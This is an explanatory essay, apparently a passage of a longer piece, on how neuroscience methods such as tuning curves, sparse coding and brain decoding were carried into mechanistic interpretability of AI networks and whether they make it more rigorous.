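# Neuroscience methods in AI research and the case that they make it more rigorous

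## Brains and artificial networks as objects of study

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating elements joined by adjustable connections. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the connections, often billions of them, without anyone recording what each one is for. Researchers therefore have to investigate a trained network to learn how it arrives at its answers, much as a physiologist investigates an organ. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and computations.

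Many methods in AI research come from neuroscience, or appear to. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that neuroscientists have a head start of several decades in analysing complex networks, and that their methods are therefore relevant to artificial ones. Whether those methods also make AI research more rigorous is harder to settle. It depends partly on how similar brains and artificial networks are, and partly on how the methods passed from one field to the other.

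### Units, layers and activations

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight (a positive or negative number that training has set), adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the unit's activation. One common choice of $f$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and $b = 0$. Inputs of 2 and 3 give a sum of 1.5, which is also the activation. If the second input rises to 7, the sum falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. The first input excites the unit and the second inhibits it.

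Nerve cells similarly receive signals at synapses, some exciting and some inhibiting, and fire if enough excitation arrives within a short time. *A Neural Network* (2023), an explainer comparing the language model GPT-3 with the brain, likens a unit's activation to a neuron's firing rate, which averages out the timing of single pulses, or spikes. As *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, a spike is all-or-nothing, while a unit passes on a continuous number. Averaging hides this difference, so the comparison holds for firing rates but not for anything a brain encodes in the exact timing of its spikes.

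Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier ones as input. For a given input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something. A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a property or concept, and it need not line up with any single unit. Suppose a layer has two units and a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3 and 4 give the feature a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Activations of 5 and 0 give it a strength of 3, although the first unit is more active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that interpretability researchers have moved from units towards features because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts.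 A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

### From text to a prediction

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how these models turn text into a prediction. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. In their example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding layer then replaces each number with a learned vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean.

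A series of blocks updates these vectors. Each block has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may start out with traces of both animals and sport, and lose the traces of animals if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each block also has a feed-forward part, made of units like the one above, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and many of their experiments read from it or write to it.

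After the last block, a linear layer turns the final vector into a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole network again. This random pick is largely why chatbots answer the same question differently each time. Before the pick, running the same text through the same weights produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

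### Ways of studying brains, and their counterparts

Neuroscientists have four main ways of working:

- In single-cell recording, a fine electrode picks up the spikes of one neuron while an animal sees or does something. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used it in 1959 to find neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in a particular place.
- Brain imaging, above all functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), follows changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point.
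- Lesion studies infer what a region does from what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to it.
- Stimulation drives neurons directly, with electric current or, in optogenetics, with light.

Mineault and colleagues set the methods of the two fields side by side in ten pairs, here in shortened form.

| Aim | In brains | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Vary a stimulus step by step, record a neuron | Vary an input step by step, read a unit |
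| Preferred stimuli | Map what excites or inhibits a neuron | Compute the input that excites a unit most |
| Causal manipulation | Electrical stimulation, optogenetics, control by heat | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Circuit analysis | Map the wiring between neurons (connectomics) | Trace circuits across layers |
| Population analysis | Coordinated activity of many neurons | Distributed representations |
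| Dimensionality reduction | Principal component analysis and its relatives | The same techniques, on activations |
| Sparse representations | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |
| Comparing representations | Representational similarity analysis, canonical correlation analysis | Centered kernel alignment |
| Decoding | Multivariate pattern analysis | Probes |
| Dynamics | Attractors and bifurcations | The same concepts, on recurrent networks |

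Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from activations.

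Some pairs match more closely than others. Dimensionality reduction is the same calculation in both fields. Circuit analysis is a looser match because a wiring map of a brain shows which neurons connect, while a researcher tracing a circuit in an artificial network also has the exact strength and sign of every connection.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

An interpretability method can resemble one from neuroscience for several reasons. Interpretability researchers may have borrowed it deliberately or reinvented it without knowing of the older version, or both fields may have taken it from somewhere else, usually statistics. The difference matters for rigor because researchers who knowingly borrow a method can also read what neuroscientists wrote about how it goes wrong, while those who reinvent it may have to repeat the mistakes.

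To tell these histories apart, it helps to check the early papers' citations, their name for the method, and whether the people involved had worked in the other field.

AI researchers borrowed representational similarity analysis from neuroscience. For every pair of inputs, they calculate how alike the two patterns of activity are, then compare the resulting grid of similarities across systems. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report that the method's inventors first proposed it for comparing different kinds of brain-imaging data, and they credit the neuroscientists' 2008 paper. Researchers who apply it to networks have kept the name. Barrett's and Morcos's careers are also evidence of borrowing. Morcos had published on activity in the cortex, and Barrett on how model nervous systems compensate for lost neurons, before they joined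 colleagues to delete units from image classifiers.

Probes, which are models trained to read a system's internal states, look like a reinvention of a neuroscience method. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience papers from 2003 onwards and write that several groups later introduced it to artificial networks. That wording is also compatible with borrowing, but the early network papers suggest reinvention. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, motivate the method with information theory and compare their probes to thermometers; their introduction and survey of related work discuss other research on networks but no brain studies. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), perhaps the earliest studies of this kind, from 2015, aimed to evaluate word embeddings, and the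 same idea appeared concurrently in computer vision. The two fields also use different terms, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that what neuroscientists call decoder models are called "probes" in interpretability. Even in 2026, Barez and colleagues attribute the origin of probing classifiers to language-processing researchers. AI researchers may still have picked up the idea from a talk or a conversation without citing it, but they probably did not borrow it knowingly, since they date its origin about twelve years too late.

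Canonical correlation analysis comes from statistics, where Harold Hotelling published it in 1936. Given two sets of measurements, it finds a combination of variables from each set so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. Neuroscientists have since used it on recordings from different brain areas, and machine-learning researchers have used it on the layers of artificial networks.

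Some methods draw on both neuroscience and machine learning. Sparse autoencoders appear to borrow from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues write that they build directly on decades of work in sparse coding, and cite the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) first. But Mineault and colleagues point out that techniques for finding sparse representations are often, strictly speaking, machine-learning methods, even when neuroscience motivated them.

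Vocabulary is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a field can adopt another's words without its methods. *Trading places*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, calls mechanistic interpretability's connection to neuroscience "explicit" and describes the work as a sort of connectomics in artificial systems. Yet Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a central figure in this research, has also compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he recalls that he used to be "pretty skeptical" of the brain comparison and changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. By that account, the resemblance between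 findings came first for him, and useful feedback from neuroscientists was a further benefit.

### What an experimenter can do

Olah also wrote the best-known comparison of the two fields, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). In it he says he knows little about neuroscience, and he lists reasons why interpretability research is much easier.

The most obvious advantage of artificial networks is that they are easier to record. A researcher can run millions of images through a network, read every unit's response to each, and return to the same units the next day. The readings contain no noise, and the units do not fatigue. Mineault and colleagues reported in 2024 that near-complete recording of brains at the level of single neurons was still limited to a small worm and the zebrafish. For mice, they cite a record of up to a million neurons at once, which is still a small part of the animal's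 brain.

Researchers can also read the weight of every connection in an artificial network directly. Neuroscientists have spent years mapping the wiring of small brains, and Olah notes that even a finished map doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Image networks apply the same unit at every position in the picture, so one investigation covers thousands of copies. Olah puts the first area of the human visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, at about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for one team to examine them all. Nobody can do that by hand for a large language model, so this advantage has shrunk as the networks researchers want to study have grown.

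Artificial networks are also easier to intervene on than brains. An experimenter can overwrite any activation or weight and leave everything else as it was at that moment. Neuroscientists can silence or activate neurons with light, but they have very limited means of reshaping a circuit's activity, according to Mineault and colleagues.

Researchers can also all study the same network. Two laboratories that study the same species still study different brains, and each loses access to its neurons when the electrode is removed or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators could all refer to unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who doubted this could check. This is possible only when the weights are public. When a company keeps them private, outside researchers have less access to its model than a neuroscientist has to a mouse. Olah is also glad not to have to weigh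 an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment, though he thinks people should ask at what point networks themselves might deserve such concern.

Some of the differences limit what neuroscience can offer. Cortical neurons are noisy, and Mineault and colleagues observe that much of the neuroscientist's toolkit exists to get good estimates from partial, noisy recordings. Interpretability researchers have little use for these tools because they can read an artificial network's activations exactly. They still face sampling error, however, because they have to choose the inputs, and a unit that looks like a car detector on a million photographs may respond to something else on the next million.

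Brains are also recurrent, meaning that signals loop back, and neuroscientists have built methods for describing how this activity changes over time. A transformer runs from the first block to the last, and loops only in that its output becomes part of its next input. According to Mineault and colleagues, it has no natural description as a system moving through a space of states, so these methods do not apply to it directly.

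Brains and artificial networks also differ in scale and history. Mineault and colleagues count about 100 trillion synaptic connections in the human neocortex, and at least a hundred times fewer weights in the largest transformers they considered. The smaller size does not necessarily make networks easier to study. Mineault and colleagues suggest that representations in networks may be denser and more tangled than those in brains, where neurons with similar tuning often sit close together, which gives anatomists a clue. Evolution has also conserved many principles of neural organisation across species, so biologists can learn about one species' brain by studying another's. Artificial networks have no true inheritance of this kind, but researchers can, in principle, know a network's history completely, including every stimulus it has seen and the learning rule that set its weights, as Barrett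 and colleagues point out.

Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2018 that networks were still not well understood despite this access. They concluded that neuroscience needs better instruments for recording and mapping neurons, but that these will not explain how a brain computes without theories and methods of analysis. Eight years later, Barez and colleagues still begin their survey by saying of networks that "we do not understand how they work". The access makes it far easier to test a claim about a network than one about a brain, but researchers still have to come up with the right claim and recognise a test that could prove it wrong.

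## Finding what a unit responds to: from tuning curves to sparse features

The simplest claim about a neuron or a unit is that it responds to a particular thing. Neuroscientists learned to test such claims on the visual system, where they can control what the animal sees.

### Receptive fields and tuning curves

In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler shone small spots of light on the cat's retina and recorded from single cells. A typical cell fired more when the spot fell inside a small disc and less when it fell on the ring around it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, took the same approach to the visual cortex, hoping that comparing successive stages would show what each contributes to vision. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cortical neurons stayed silent when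 shown spots, until one day in 1958 the two men slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell had responded to the faint straight shadow cast by the slide's edge as it moved, not to the dot.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which light changes its firing. To map it, an experimenter flashes a spot at one position after another and marks where firing rises and where it falls. In many cortical neurons the excitatory positions form a strip, with inhibitory strips alongside. A toy version on a grid of nine positions shows why such a neuron ignores spots. Suppose that light at each position contributes

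$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and that the neuron fires only as far as the total exceeds 2. One spot on the middle column gives 2, and the neuron stays silent. A vertical bar covering that column gives 6, and the neuron fires at a strength of 4. A horizontal bar gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does light over the whole grid.

To measure a tuning curve, the experimenter keeps the bar in place and turns it a few degrees at a time. Each orientation has to appear many times, because a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next. The average firing rate, plotted against the angle $\theta$, usually forms a single hump, roughly

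$$r(\theta) = r_0 + A\,e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $r_0$ is the baseline rate, $A$ the height of the hump, $\theta_0$ the preferred orientation and $\sigma$ the width. In monkeys, Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, found cells much like the cat's, with smaller receptive fields and a sharper dependence on orientation.

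A tuning curve covers only the property the experimenter thought to vary. Experimenters can record from a neuron with an electrode for a few hours at best, so they can test only a short list of stimuli, and the neuron might respond more strongly to something they never showed it. If Hubel and Wiesel had stopped after testing spots of light, they would have recorded the cortical cells as unresponsive.

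### Curve detectors in an image network

Researchers who study artificial networks can search directly for the stimulus that a unit responds to most, and they can also repeat the physiologist's experiments. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested the units of an image classifier the way an electrophysiologist tests neurons. Many units responded selectively to the curvature of an outline wherever it appeared in the picture, and were almost as selective as the best examples from V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system.

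In *Curve Detectors*, the most thorough study of this kind, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claim that ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves, each at its own orientation. They chose curves because researchers already agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about anything more complex, and because curves are easy to draw.

They began by computing the input that excites each unit most. Starting from a random image $x$, a program works out how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises it:

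$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the program repeats the step many times. This procedure, gradient ascent, needs the exact derivative of the activation, which an electrode cannot measure. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) regard this as causal evidence, because the program added everything in the image to make the unit fire more.

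But such an image is far more extreme than any photograph, and a unit could behave differently at ordinary levels of activation. Cammarata and his co-authors therefore measured how unit 379 responded to natural images. It fired for 11% of them. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves pointing more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred direction. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves.

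Many of the images that excited the unit most were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers checked this by multiplying the activations in the layer below by the weights into unit 379, which showed that the curved parts of the picture were driving it. However, the unit very rarely fires strongly, and most of the images that excite it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, partly because Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves after hours of sorting. They may be right, since a closer look at many of the unlabelled images revealed faint curves, but the evidence for nearly half of the unit's output is less direct.

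Cammarata and colleagues next tested artificial curves, modelling the experiment on studies of curve-selective neurons in animals. They drew thousands of arcs with different orientations and curvatures. Some of the drawings excited the unit to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and filling made little difference, while straight lines and sharp angles excited it less than curves did. As the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response faded and the response of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. Together, the ten tuning curves covered most orientations. One weakness was that changes of angle too small to notice could shift the response by several standard deviations.

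Finally, the researchers examined the weights and found that each curve unit receives excitation from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, positioned along the arc it detects. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they used this account to set the weights of new curve units by hand, without training. The responses of these units approximate those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is the hardest test of the five, because a vague or mistaken account of the mechanism would have produced units that behave differently. The match doesn't prove that the account is complete, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

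Olah and his co-authors call the use of natural examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves classic methods of visual neuroscience, and they believe the combined evidence meets that field's standards. Studying the curve detectors this way took them months, although they had expected it to take a week.

### Why the single unit proved a poor basis

Other units are harder to interpret than curve detectors. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Gradient ascent on this unit produces images of whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, which have no unifying property. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. They make circuits hard to interpret because, as Olah and his co-authors point out, a connection between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

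*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects the early work on single units with the neuron doctrine, the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. By the time AI researchers adopted that view, neuroscientists had collected much evidence that single biological neurons often do not have one meaning either.

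Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2013 analysis of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory. Two monkeys saw two of four objects in sequence, then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Four choices for the first object, three for the second and two tasks gave 24 conditions. Many of the 237 recorded neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depended on several aspects of the task at once. One neuron, for example, responded to a certain object when it came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task.

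The neuroscientists then removed ordinary selectivity from the data. They added noise to each neuron's responses until its average was the same for both tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. Checked one at a time, the neurons would then have shown no preference for either task. A classifier that used the whole population's responses could still identify which task the monkey was doing, and its accuracy grew as the trial went on.

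Mixed selectivity may even be useful. Suppose a downstream neuron should fire for object A in the recall task or object B in the recognition task, but not for the other two pairings. It cannot do this by weighing and adding inputs that each depend on the object alone or the task alone. Adding an input that fires only for object A in the recall task makes this possible. The 2013 analysis counted how many such groupings of the conditions a simple readout could achieve and used the count to estimate the number of dimensions the activity spans. With enough neurons, the estimate reached 24, the maximum for 24 conditions, while simulated neurons tuned to one aspect each stayed below 8. The estimate dropped when the monkeys made mistakes. It is less certain how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited mixing of this kind in both prefrontal and parietal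 cortex, though more in prefrontal.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the easily interpretable units in a network are at least the important ones. To measure interpretability, they adapted an index from neuroscience. For each unit they calculated its mean activation for every class of image, then compared the highest of these means with the mean for all other classes:

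$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with a mean activation of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class. The researchers measured a unit's importance by setting its activation to zero and recording how much worse the network performed on new images.

They did this in a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If selective units mattered most, ranking units by selectivity and by importance would give similar lists. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095, which is close to none. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so selective units were, if anything, less important. Most of that negative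 correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) write that "cat neurons" were no more important than units with no obvious preference.

Other researchers soon disputed how much follows from this. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy hides what single units do. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on one of them, it loses only 0.05 points overall. Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction in activation space did, although the difference in overall accuracy was small. The damage from removing a unit was usually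 concentrated in a few classes.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) discusses another problem with deleting one unit at a time. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. They found that the selectivity was unnecessary and that reducing it improved performance in some cases.

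None of this counts against the curve detectors, because a unit that responds to curves fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity is low even though its meaning is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Their result undermines the habit, common in both fields, of picking out the cells with the most striking preferences and assuming the rest matter less.

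### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If one unit takes part in several features and one feature involves several units, researchers need a way to divide up the activations other than by unit. Olah and his co-authors suspected that networks spread features over many units to fit in more features than they have units, which they call superposition. This can work as long as only a few features are present at once, because their overlaps then rarely cause confusion.

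Neuroscientists already had a mathematical method for finding directions under this assumption. In 1996 Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why neurons in the visual cortex have the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel found. They proposed that the cortex describes each scene with a small selection from a large stock of patterns. For a patch of a photograph $x$, a list of patterns $\phi_i$ and a coefficient $a_i$ for how much of each pattern is present, they minimised

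$$E = \Big\|x - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the sum of patterns that should reproduce it. The second penalizes active coefficients. One choice for $S$ is the absolute value, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. The procedure alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the patterns. On photographs of natural scenes, it produced small oriented edges at particular positions, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the cortex.

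A sparse autoencoder has almost the same objective, but $x$ is now a list of activations from another network. An encoder calculates the strength of each feature, and a decoder adds up the feature directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Training usually holds each direction's length at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values of $f$.

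Take a layer with two units and three features: A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.6, 0.8). Both units are polysemantic, because the first responds to A and C and the second to B and C. Suppose the activations are 3 and 4. A strength of 3 for A and 4 for B reproduces them exactly, but so does a strength of 5 for C alone, so the reconstruction error is zero for both explanations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for A and B together and 0.5 for C, so the objective is lower for C. The best strength for C is 4.95, slightly below the true 5, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the small error it introduces.

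If A and B really were present together in this example, the method would wrongly report C. The data alone do not settle which explanation is right, so the method chooses between them by assuming sparseness.

Sparse coding finds the coefficients by solving a separate optimisation problem for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to calculate them in one pass, which is much faster but less accurate. In the example, a unit in the encoder with weights $e_1$ and $e_2$ and no constant gives the correct coefficient for C only if $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2 = 1$. At least one of the weights must then be positive, so the unit also fires when only A or only B is present. A negative constant can suppress these false alarms, but the unit then misses C when C is weak.

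### What sparse autoencoders found, and how their standing changed

Anthropic's researchers made the method prominent in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They took a small language model whose only feed-forward layer had 512 units and broke that layer's activations down into 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in computer code or to flattery. Roughly two thirds of the 34 million were never active in the researchers' sample, so the number of usable features was much smaller.

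The curve detectors provided a rare chance to check sparse autoencoders against an earlier prediction. The tuning curves of the ten units had left gaps at certain orientations, which Cammarata and his co-authors attributed partly to other units that respond to two orientations each. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same network found features that fill such gaps. These features showed the expected tuning when tested with synthetic curves, as in the 2020 study. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into simpler features. This is better evidence than a list of features with plausible names, because the 2020 results had already indicated which orientations were missing.

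In 2025 the method's standing fell, partly because its results were unstable. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. Patrick Leask and others found that the features also depend on the size of the autoencoder and that many can be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for scientists, Germany and fame. This resembles the choice between C and the pair A and B in the example above. Hu and colleagues conclude from such results that the features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite work from 2026 in which individual features varied between training runs but the subspaces spanned by groups of features were reproducible. If that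 holds up, researchers can trust claims about a group of related features more than claims about a single one.

The other reason was that simpler methods did as well or better on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and others compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, including conditions that ought to favour sparse features, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage for sparse features. Researchers also found that sparse autoencoders yield plausible features even from networks with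 random weights.

These comparisons fairly test one use, which is detecting a concept that the researcher has already chosen and can supply labelled examples of. A probe will usually win there because it learns from the labels, while the autoencoder divides up the activations without any information about which concepts will be tested. The autoencoder's defenders reply that it is meant for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. The missing curve detectors support this argument to some extent, although in that case the researchers knew roughly what to expect. By 2026 sparse features had become one candidate among several. Hu and his co-authors list them beside units, circuits and patterns across whole populations, and recommend treating the choice as a hypothesis to test.

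Sparse autoencoders therefore derive from a neuroscientific theory of the brain. Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding as an account of how the visual cortex represents images, not as a tool for interpreting recordings of neurons, and its success in predicting receptive fields was evidence for that account. Interpretability researchers kept the objective, added an encoder from machine learning, and used the result to analyse artificial neural networks. The evidence from the visual cortex does not carry over to these networks. Even within the brain, the 2013 analysis of prefrontal cortex found rather dense activity, with many neurons responding in each condition. Neuroscientists who faced mixed selectivity largely turned to methods that analyse the whole population at once, without first dividing its activity into separate features.

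## Reading information out: from brain decoding to probes

Decoding is one way to analyse a whole population at once. A researcher records many patterns of activity, labels each with what the subject was seeing or doing, and fits a rule that predicts the label from the pattern. If the rule also works on new patterns, the activity carries information about the labels.

### Decoding brain images

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres wide. The traditional analysis averages the response over all the voxels in a region, which can hide a difference. If chairs produce responses of 3 and 1 in two voxels and shoes produce 1 and 3, both averages are 2. Multivariate pattern analysis keeps the voxels separate and compares the patterns.

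The Cognitive Neuroscience Society dates the first demonstration to 2001, when Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues published *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. Some areas of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, respond most strongly to faces and others to places, and neuroscientists disagreed about whether these areas are specialised for those categories.

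The researchers split each person's scans into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs. To distinguish chairs from shoes, they correlated the pattern for chairs on the even runs with the patterns for chairs and for shoes on the odd runs. If the two chair patterns correlated more strongly, they counted the identification as correct. They got 96% of such comparisons right, and 94% when they left out every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories. Patterns from photographs also matched patterns from line drawings of the same category, so the result did not depend on the brightness or contrast of the photographs.

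Haxby and his co-authors only compared correlations, but many later studies train a classifier. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the usual procedure. Each voxel is one dimension of a space, and each presentation of a stimulus is a point in it. The researcher trains a linear classifier on part of the data to find a flat boundary between the points for different stimuli, then tests it on the rest. This is repeated until each part has been the test data once. *MVPA-Light*, a paper on a software toolbox, applies such a classifier to the 2001 scans with all eight categories at once. When the classifier got a face wrong, it tended to label it a cat, the only other living thing in the set.

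### The same procedure on a network

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a network, records the activations $h$ of one layer for each, and fits a classifier. Alain and Bengio write it as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $p$ gives a probability for each label, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one label, and $b$ holds one constant per label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct labels become as probable as possible, and leaves the network's own weights alone. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs kept out of the training. If $h$ were a list of voxel responses, every step would be the same.

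Alain and Bengio placed linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each to name the class of the picture. The error fell from 99% on the raw image to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Each layer computes its output only from what earlier layers pass on, so it cannot add information about the picture. Later layers instead rearrange the information until a flat boundary can separate the classes. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information, even though a more powerful one could in principle find the class in the pixels.

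### Information present and information used

Haxby and colleagues' analysis shows that weak responses in the cortex carry information about an object's category. They concluded that these responses are an integral part of how the cortex represents objects, but scans like these can't show whether any other part of the brain uses that information.

Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know which information a classifier relies on. For example, most neurons in an area called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet classifiers decode motion better from the primary visual cortex, probably because that area has a slight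 bias in its responses to different directions that is detectable at the scale of voxels. A researcher who ranked the two areas by decoding accuracy would get their roles in motion perception backwards.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tried to find which of the information decodable from brain activity could guide a decision. They used brain scans of 15 people viewing 92 pictures of animate and inanimate things. Around each voxel, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two categories apart from the local pattern of activity. They then measured each picture's distance from the classifier's boundary, a method described in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*. If the brain uses the same information to decide, people should categorise pictures far from the boundary faster, because those are the clearer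 cases. To test this, the researchers timed 50 other people categorising the same pictures.

The classifiers could decode animacy at 11,745 voxels. Distance from the boundary predicted reaction times to animate pictures at 6,410 voxels, and to inanimate pictures at none. The classifiers could distinguish humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times at none of them. In a second set of scans, the researchers could also decode animacy in the prefrontal cortex, but they found no evidence that the information there was in a form suited to the decision.

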